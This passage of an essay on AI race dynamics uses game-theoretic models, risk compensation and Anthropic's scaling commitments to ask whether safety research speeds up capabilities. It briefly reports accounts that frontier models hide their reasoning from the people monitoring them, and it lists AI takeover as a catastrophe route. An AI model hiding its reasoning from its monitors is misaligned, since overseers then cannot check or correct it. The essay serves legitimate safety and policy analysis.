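Interpretability is a second test of whether safety researchers produce more than their share of important ideas. In early 2023 Hendrycks couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of it. The participant who predicted that it would help capabilities cited a December 2022 paper on state space models, an alternative to the transformer. To find out why these models were worse than transformers at language, the researchers gave them simple artificial tasks, one based on a mechanism that interpretability researchers had found in transformers. The models were bad at recalling earlier words and comparing them. The researchers then designed a new component to do both, which closed most of the gap.

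This is a real route from interpretability to capabilities, but so far a minor one, because the transformer remains the standard design. It also shows that an ordinary finding about how models work can have side effects on capabilities, even when the original research introduces no new training method. A researcher who measured the original finding's effect on a model's accuracy would have found none.

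RLHF's influence extended beyond chatbots. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its method for training R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The method relied heavily on reinforcement learning with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so this part of the training needed no human ratings. But it still applied reinforcement learning to a large language model, and the RLHF teams had spent years making that practical.

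It is hard to say how much RLHF contributed to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning was already a large field with no particular connection to safety, and someone would surely have tried it on language models once they were good enough. But even a small head start could matter, because the effect is g × τ, the speedup from a technique multiplied by how much sooner it arrived, and g is large for a technique that most leading companies now use. If RLHF brought reasoning models forward by two months, and they made the field 10% faster, that adds about six days. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates don't include this effect, since they were arguing about ChatGPT in early 2023.

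## What models of AI races assume and imply

Capability gains can also do harm by changing how developers compete, as Habryka feared ChatGPT had done. Researchers use game theory to study race dynamics, or how competition changes developers' speed and spending on safety. The models are drastically simplified, but they are precise enough for researchers to work out what follows when a safety researcher publishes a result that every developer can use.

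### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
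- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains seε/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, so

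s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team gets anything in return, since both would have had the same chance of winning if both had taken full precautions. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%. Each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so cutting safety costs it less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

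| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. So does a higher µ, because cutting corners then rarely makes up for a large difference in capability. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can reduce the risk when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks and the strongest team always wins, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak, which is less likely with more teams.

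When everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Let Δ be the gap between the top two teams. If the leader chooses s, the team in second place has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ to overtake. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team stays behind as long as s is no more than

Δ/e,

so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety the same lead can buy.

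Supporters and critics of racing also disagree about enmity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do, but a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. They reject this argument, partly because racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and partly because the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* already take the danger to themselves into account, and they still cut safety. Doubt about domination would change their behaviour more, because a country with less to fear from losing has lower enmity (e).

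The model also implies that capability externalities don't change the chance of disaster if they help every team equally. If a safety researcher publishes a finding that adds 0.3 to every team's capability, the gaps between teams stay the same, so every team is as careful as before. A shared safety finding that halves the score teams give up for each unit of safety, however, would move the two teams in the table's first row from s = 1/2 to complete safety when they know nothing about capabilities. But the model doesn't represent time, so it leaves out the harm that capability gains do by leaving less time for safety research.

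### When the strongest team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, two states compete for a powerful military technology, and a state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. State i beats state j with probability

exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)],

where m is how decisive a lead in performance is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

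More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. If AI progress now comes mostly from scaling up and refining known methods, the race is probably fairly decisive.

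Luck also changes the effect of information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. In one example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6. Beliefs about the gap can matter as much as the gap itself. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and quickly built long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four.

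### How developers can spend safety on speed

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* is an online version of a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. It presents a puzzle in which safety researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government, yet the systems that companies deploy several years later are just as risky as before.

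The likely explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. A developer can use a safety breakthrough to make its existing product safer, or to build a more capable product that is as dangerous as the old one. Competition pushes it towards the more capable product. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that this can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

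Companies at a "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive, can't turn a safety gain into performance, so all of it reduces risk. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. More cautious companies have held back some performance and can add it once it seems safe enough. If alignment keeps getting cheaper, they eventually reach the boundary too, and further improvements then make everyone safer.

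A race can cancel the benefit of a safety improvement without raising total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers an overall increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in the Trager model it happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins.

An increase is easier to get in a simpler model with only one laboratory. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, assumes that people outside the laboratory do an amount S of safety work and the laboratory then chooses a capability level C. The chance of survival is exp(−C/S). The laboratory values survival at C + k, where k is how much it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. It maximises

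exp(−C/S) × (C + k),

which gives C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. With k = 0, every bit of extra safety work goes into capability and the chance of survival stays at 37%. With k = 1, more safety work makes survival *less* likely. The last column adds a limit of C = 1, so that the laboratory can't go any further however safe it feels:

| Safety work, S | Capability the laboratory chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 1 |
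|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

The laboratory is acting sensibly by its own values, because it considers a more capable AI worth the extra danger. Someone who cares more about survival would disagree, and would have been better off if safety work had stopped at S = 1. Once the limit binds, though, further safety work does only good.

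One commenter on the post thought the last column was closer to reality, because developers aren't holding back much and perhaps never will. The reply was that this could change if systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The same commenter pointed out that a lot of safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which reduces the danger that the most optimistic developer will press ahead alone. That work would be useful even if risk compensation were strong.

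*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about rival states that can choose between safer and riskier versions of a technology. If they aren't yet using the riskiest version, making it safer may help less than expected or even backfire. Suppose, hypothetically, that both states use a version with a 5% chance of disaster because the 20% chance from a more powerful version deters them. Research cuts the powerful version's risk to 12%, and both states switch to it. The research had no capability externality, and both versions are at least as safe as before, but the risk from each use has more than doubled. The research would have made the world safer only if it had cut the powerful version's risk below 5%.

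Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when developers are holding back from something they could already do, and the research reduces the risk enough to change their minds but not enough to make it harmless. Developers must also know about the research and believe it. A method that makes only weaker systems safer is less of a problem, since it gives developers a reason to stick with those systems.

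### Prizes and shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race over time between three laboratories. Each uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. The safety share is fixed, and each laboratory chooses how to divide the rest. The race covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

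A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys them all. The danger at each moment rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. The danger summed over the whole period is the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

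One more month of delay usually lowers H, and a laboratory accepts the delay if H falls by enough. If the laboratories decided together, they would wait whenever a month's delay lowered H by more than 0.0025, which is what they lose each month by getting their profits later. A racing laboratory requires 0.083, or 33 times as much:

- 0.0025 is the same cost of waiting.
- 0.005 comes from bearing only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.
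- 0.075 comes from the commercial prize, which it is more likely to win if it arrives before its rivals.

Because of this difference, the laboratories race when they would all prefer a common rule on research spending:

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
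| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are illustrations. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes that half of all compute goes to capability research, and then works out how strongly the market must reward speed for laboratories to choose that share. The model therefore can't show that competition causes the current level of spending. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The prize then explains 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. (Both percentages are averages, because the prize's share depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the other cause of racing.)

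Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one cuts capability research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the incentive to race stays as strong as before.

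For safety researchers, the most useful calculation is what happens when safety research becomes more productive for everyone:

| Increase in the productivity of safety research | Risk if laboratories kept capability research at 50% | Share they actually choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 100% | 32% | 95% | 44% |

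The laboratories cancel between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by going faster. This is risk compensation again, but much milder than in the model with one laboratory. If a researcher expected a project to lower risk by 12 percentage points, the actual reduction would be about nine, which is still a large benefit.

### Whether a shared capability gain speeds everyone up

Gan's equations imply that a capability gain available to everyone does not speed up laboratories that are holding back, contrary to what the minimal-externalities rule assumes. In his model, a laboratory's payoff depends on when it arrives, whether it wins the prize and how much hazard builds up, not on how much compute it uses. Suppose a published finding makes everyone's capability research 10% more productive. Because speed rises with the square root of research compute, a laboratory can keep its old pace with 1/1.1²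 ≈ 83% of the compute it used before. It had already chosen the pace it preferred, given the danger and the competition. So it cuts capability research from 50% to about 41% of its compute, uses the freed compute to serve customers and still takes 18 months.

Four laboratories would respond differently because they already put all the compute they can into capability research and would go faster if they could. The same finding shortens their takeoff from 14.6 months to about 13.7.

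The effects of safety research and capability research therefore both depend on whether developers are holding back. Developers that are holding back use some of a safety gain to go faster, but they can absorb a capability gain without speeding up. Developers that are already going as fast as they can keep all of a safety gain, but a capability gain speeds them up. Avoiding capability externalities therefore matters most when developers are not holding back, which is also when ordinary safety research is most reliably good.

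Real companies are probably somewhere in between. They earn money from customers, which Gan's payoff omits, and a company limited by money or chips might use a more productive method to go faster even if it worried about the danger. Other models also give mixed results. A finding that helps every developer is a bit like cheaper compute, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that cheaper compute can make developers more or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with spending. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the number of companies determines whether it raises or lowers the risk.

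Publishing all capability research would have a different effect from publishing one result. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory releases every finding at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, and any that speeds up progress also brings all of the shared danger closer to itself, so each wants the same slow pace as under a common rule. A single safety researcher can't bring this about, because companies would still keep their own discoveries private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings even if every company in one country published everything.

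### Whether the time would go to safety

Losing time is harmful only if somebody would have used it to reduce the danger. In Gan's model, the three laboratories would have used it for safety research. If they kept their research shares fixed, a capability gain that shortened the takeoff by 1%, or about five days, would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 75.4%, entirely because of the lost safety research. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

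The timing of a capability gain also matters in Gan's model, which counts danger only during the takeoff and starts safety knowledge from zero when the takeoff begins. A finding that only made the takeoff start a year sooner would therefore do no harm in the model. Soares would object that the lost year might have been used for slow theoretical work, which the model leaves out.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that capability research can also increase a developer's safety budget, meaning how much usefulness it is willing to give up for safety. Suppose a company needs a model that scores at least 90 for usefulness. If its best model scores 95, it can give up five points for slower but safer methods. If a new technique raises the score to 105, it can give up 15. The budget grows in this way if the requirement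 is fixed, for example because the model must be good enough to do safety research. But if the company needs 90 because its rivals are at 90, a technique that everyone can use raises the requirement by the same ten points and leaves the safety budget unchanged.

### Whether it widens a careful leader's lead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, a capability gain that only the leader can use lowers the risk. An extra 0.1 of lead raises the leader's safety by 0.1/e, and the risk depends only on the winner's safety. An equal gain that reaches only the second-place team lowers the leader's safety by the same amount. The minimal-externalities rule treats all these gains alike, which is reasonable for published research that every team can read, but less so for work that stays inside one company.

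Gan's model gives some idea of how long a lead has to be to matter commercially. A laboratory that arrives L months before a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by exp(0.075L). Against two rivals who are level with each other, this gives:

| Lead | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 1 month | 35% |
| 3 months | 38% |
| 6 months | 44% |
| 12 months | 55% |
| 24 months | 75% |

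A laboratory with a three-month lead could therefore spend all three months on safety and lose only about five percentage points of its chance of winning. But this would make the world only slightly safer. Each laboratory produces a third of the total hazard, so if the leader alone slowed down by three months, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. If all three laboratories did, it would fall to about 68%.

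The two models differ on the value of a lead because they make different assumptions about which AIs are dangerous. A careful leader can protect everyone if only the first AI is dangerous, but if every developer's AI is dangerous, the leader's care reduces only the risk from its own AI, unless it can use its position to make the others safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races also become more dangerous when the loser's choices affect the outcome, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

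A longer lead can also change how the others behave. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. A more capable and more hostile state cuts corners, and the danger falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this kind of behaviour in people. Participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment was a simple game, and a company's board may not behave like its participants. But if it does, a gain that makes the leader more careful could make its pursuers more reckless. Jensen and colleagues also find in their modelling that subsidising a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals can do harm.

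## Holding back versus trying to lead

If companies will build very capable AI anyway, a safety researcher who declines to advance capabilities may only leave the work to people who worry less about the danger. Anthropic's founders reasoned roughly this way, and the company has publicly defended the idea since 2023.

### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company exists largely because its founders thought safety researchers need "frontier" models, the most capable ones of the day. It gives four reasons:

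- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

Access to another company's finished product isn't enough for much of this research.

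A company at the front might also influence its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt published safety methods, and they copy practices that attract good staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company that is behind can influence others this way to some extent, but he thinks it works better for the leader. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

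Finally, a company that is ahead can spend its lead on safety, by stopping to fix a problem while its rivals catch up. As an argument for trying to lead, the whole case has four premises:

1. Nobody can stop the race.
2. The leader can keep its lead.
3. The leader is more careful than the companies that would otherwise be in front.
4. The leader will slow down when it matters.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the argument that a research team must get ahead of the competition because, by its own account, it has the "purest motivations". They called it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably sustain a large lead over the whole field. They thought that even a team with such a lead might reduce risk more by putting the extra resources into safety research.

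Suppose 100 researchers could either run a leading laboratory, with 90 working on capabilities and 10 on safety, or all work on safety using older models. The laboratory would get more safety research done only if its models made each safety researcher more than ten times as productive, even before counting any harm from the capability gains. This comparison is a little unfair to laboratories, because investors who pay for AI products would mostly not have paid for safety research instead. A successful laboratory may therefore employ more safety researchers than its founders could otherwise have funded.

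### Can anyone stop the race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually have in mind, then revise its payoffs in three steps. The last column works out how likely a country must think it is that the other will hold back before holding back becomes its own better choice:

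| | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Holding back is better if the other's chance of doing so exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never better |
| Racing endangers the racers too | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never better |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never better |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

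The last row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other is likely to join. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the 33% is illustrative.

The table also shows that the danger of racing and doubts about domination aren't enough to make holding back the better choice. It becomes better only when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, so the argument depends heavily on whether countries can cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to cooperation between rivals during the Cold War, and to the large data centres that AI training needs, which are fairly easy to monitor. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms could eventually make such data centres unnecessary, and that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement. They also consider deterrence, in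 which countries threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They think it might buy time but could lead to war, and they don't decide whether to recommend it.

They also warn that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary. In 2025 they argued that no such race between countries was under way. Governments were investing fairly little in leading models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download.

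That claim was about countries, and companies are clearly competing hard. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies in "an outright race" for customers and investors. But their leaders have started saying they want to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for improving AI capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman publicly praised the proposal.

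None of these statements limits how fast anyone develops AI. Still, in a stag hunt it helps to know that the other players would prefer to cooperate. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He may be right that nobody can stop the race, but companies and governments might still be able to slow it, which would weaken the case for getting to the front as fast as possible.

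### How long a lead lasts

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect any lead in AI to be short. Catching up is easier than pushing forward, partly because a follower can train on the leader's outputs. A rival government can also steal the model. They place AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, and think a company would need far more than a few months to reach level four or five, where it could resist the best-equipped states. A rival that feared domination might also attack the leader's data centres.

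A lead may also have to be very large to be decisive. If capabilities grow gradually, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. Supporters of racing often imagine instead that once it passes some threshold of capability, the leader can dominate everyone still below it.

Trying to stay ahead can bring dangerous AI closer by more time than the lead lasts. Suppose a new method puts a company six months ahead of where it would have been, and its rivals copy the method after two months. The company has had an extra lead for two months, but everyone is now six months closer to dangerous AI.

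AI systems that do research might make a lead last by letting the leader improve faster and faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case nobody would have won. For now, a lasting lead still seems "highly dubious". Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning at present, but it overtook its rivals to get there, and one of them could overtake it.

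### Whether the leader is more careful

Any laboratory can believe that it has the purest motivations, and several can each believe that they are the most careful, but at most one of them can be right.

Anthropic's early conduct is some evidence for its position, because it shows that a company can study a leading model without immediately pushing its competitors to respond. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In 2023 it said that it generally didn't publish capability research, to avoid speeding up progress.

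However, Anthropic was then a young company with no product to protect. In his notes on *Core views on AI safety*, Andy Matuschak objects that it never discusses incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. By September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Karpf, boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all with the winning company in charge.

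Some employees have similar doubts. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Researchers and other employees told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Her sources are anonymous and presumably include many of the most worried people, so we can't infer from them how common the fear is. But their accounts show that, as Anthropic hoped, developing frontier models can reveal real problems, such as models that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Mills also reports that researchers haven't found a way to control the most advanced models.

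Even a very careful leader could deal with only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: AI systems taking over, people using obedient AI to seize power, a war to stop a rival from getting AI first, a series of disruptions that society can't absorb, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Better alignment directly prevents only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, and a few months' lead gives legislators little time.

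### Slowing down when it matters

A company can use its lead to improve safety only if it is willing to stop advancing its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its capability stays below the level its developer can handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when AI is about to exceed that level. These tests are much less useful to a developer that will continue regardless of the results.

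In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained the decision by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

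Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone might be better off if all developers were careful but no single developer can bring that about. If one company paused alone, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
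- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, where caution sets a developer back most and racing is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it promises to pause only where it would lose least. This is consistent with its view of collective action, but it makes premise 4 depend on premise 2, because the company's promise to give up a lead applies only while it has one.

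The conditions may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The company uses the same threshold to define a highly capable model. It would also need clear evidence that nobody else was close before the first commitment applied. This evidence could be hard to get, since Mills reports that OpenAI also has unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones.

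On 30 November Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. News reports disagree about what the company delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases, but The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026) says the company postponed training. The difference matters because a company that only postpones a release can still use the model for its own research.

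This is the best evidence so far for premise 4, because the company accepted a delay that it had not promised and no agreement required. But six weeks is short, and the delay would do more good if others matched it. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, which is not a promise to wait.

### Restraint as a shared norm

Individual researchers also face a collective action problem. Suppose ten groups could each discover a training method this year, each with a 20% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If one group abstains, the probability falls only to 87%. But if seven of the groups belong to the safety community and all of them abstain, it falls to 49%. Each abstention then lowers it by almost six percentage points on average, compared with less than three for the group that abstained alone. When only one safety group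 holds back, another may well make the discovery instead, and a shared norm of abstaining prevents this.

The norm achieves less if safety researchers are a small part of the field. If only three of the ten groups abstain, the probability is still 79%. Restraint is therefore most useful for methods that mainly safety researchers work on, such as human feedback before 2017.

A norm against advancing capabilities may also help people trust each other. One commenter on Soares's argument thought that without such a norm, people worried about AI risk basically couldn't collaborate on anything. Someone with a dangerous idea is more likely to discuss it with colleagues who won't build it.

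The people who follow such a norm are the ones who worry most, and if they all left the leading companies, those companies would probably become less careful. But the minimal-externalities rule doesn't require anyone to leave. A researcher can take a job at a leading laboratory, use its models to study deception or monitoring, and still decline to work on making them more capable. The researcher then keeps most of the access that Anthropic considers so important. Some side effects remain, since a good safety team may help the company recruit staff and win customers.

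### The most optimistic developer decides

The unilateralist's curse also affects AI developers. If any one of them can act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

Suppose five laboratories are considering a training run. Each estimates its value to the world with a typical error of 1 unit (a standard deviation, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve), and approves if its estimate is positive. The chance that the run goes ahead depends on how many laboratories have to approve:

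| Approvals needed | If the run is actually harmful (−1) | If it is actually beneficial (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | More than 99% |
| Two | 18% | More than 99% |
| Three | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring a majority of laboratories to approve a run prevents nearly all the harmful runs and almost none of the beneficial ones. Giving every laboratory a veto is too restrictive, because the most pessimistic one then decides for everybody.

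Real laboratories would judge their own runs less accurately than this. They all have commercial reasons for optimism, so a vote among them can't correct that bias, and a laboratory that has fallen behind may vote against a rival's run just to catch up. Some votes should therefore go to people with no stake in the result.

A safety researcher can apply the same reasoning without a formal vote. If several capable groups have had an idea and not pursued it because of its capability externalities, a researcher who thinks it clearly worthwhile has probably overestimated its value. Asking a few disinterested colleagues takes little time and would catch many of these mistakes. A company far ahead of its rivals should likewise ask whether they are slower or have seen a danger it has missed.

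### What it costs in trust

A safety researcher or company that advances capabilities may also become harder to believe. In the last row of the stag hunt table, a rival holds back if it thinks there is more than a 33% chance that we will too. If a broken promise lowers its estimate from 40% to 30%, it races instead.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. The company then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, allegedly without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* makes a weaker commitment. It says that safety-motivated research must not accelerate the deployment of dangerous technologies, but also that careful researchers must not fall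 far behind.

The pause pledge was more explicit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any laboratory worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, someone involved in it argues that the policy always allowed revision, particularly if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

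The defence may be right about the wording, but rivals have to base their decisions on what they expect Anthropic to do. The loss of trust also weakens part of Anthropic's own plan. In 2023 it said that if AI proved impossible to make safe, its role would be to provide evidence and sound the alarm. Amodei acknowledges that people already accuse the company of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it. Visible sacrifices, such as the delay in November, should make its warnings more believable.

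### Restraint under different race conditions

How much a safety researcher should hold back depends partly on what developers would do with a capability gain:

| Race condition | What happens to a lead | What this implies for a safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Close race | Nobody can pause for long without losing it | Avoid capability gains, especially if developers are already going as fast as they can, and favour safeguards that cause little delay |
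| Large lead held by a careful developer | The developer can spend it on safety | Restraint matters less for gains that stay inside the company, provided it has credibly promised to use the time |
| Enforceable agreement | It matters less, because the agreement sets the pace | Mixed projects do less harm, except those that help developers get round the limit, such as cheaper training under a limit on compute |
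| Rivals who copy at once | It disappears, and everyone is further along | Restraint matters most, even for unpublished work, while good safety methods can spread without anyone having to lead |

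## Doing, publishing and releasing capability-relevant work

How much a capability gain speeds up a race depends partly on what people do with it after the discovery. A researcher can leave a new training method in a drawer, an employer can use it privately, a team can publish it, or a company can build it into a product that millions of people try. A capability externality can arise at four points, and holding back costs something different at each:

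| | How it spreads capability | What people lose by holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the research | The researcher's employer can use the result, and everyone who worked on it can take it to their next job | The safety findings that would have come with it, and the researcher's own practice |
| Publishing it | Every developer can copy the method without paying for the failed attempts | Criticism from outsiders, and safety work that others would have built on it |
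| Releasing a product | Sales pay for the next model, and rivals can train their own models on the product's outputs | Revenue, outside testing and experience of how people misuse it |
| Drawing attention to it | Investors, recruits and new competitors arrive | Public awareness of what AI can do |

RLHF went through all four, but different people made the decisions. Christiano had left OpenAI nearly two years before it released ChatGPT.

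### Hype and the research behind it

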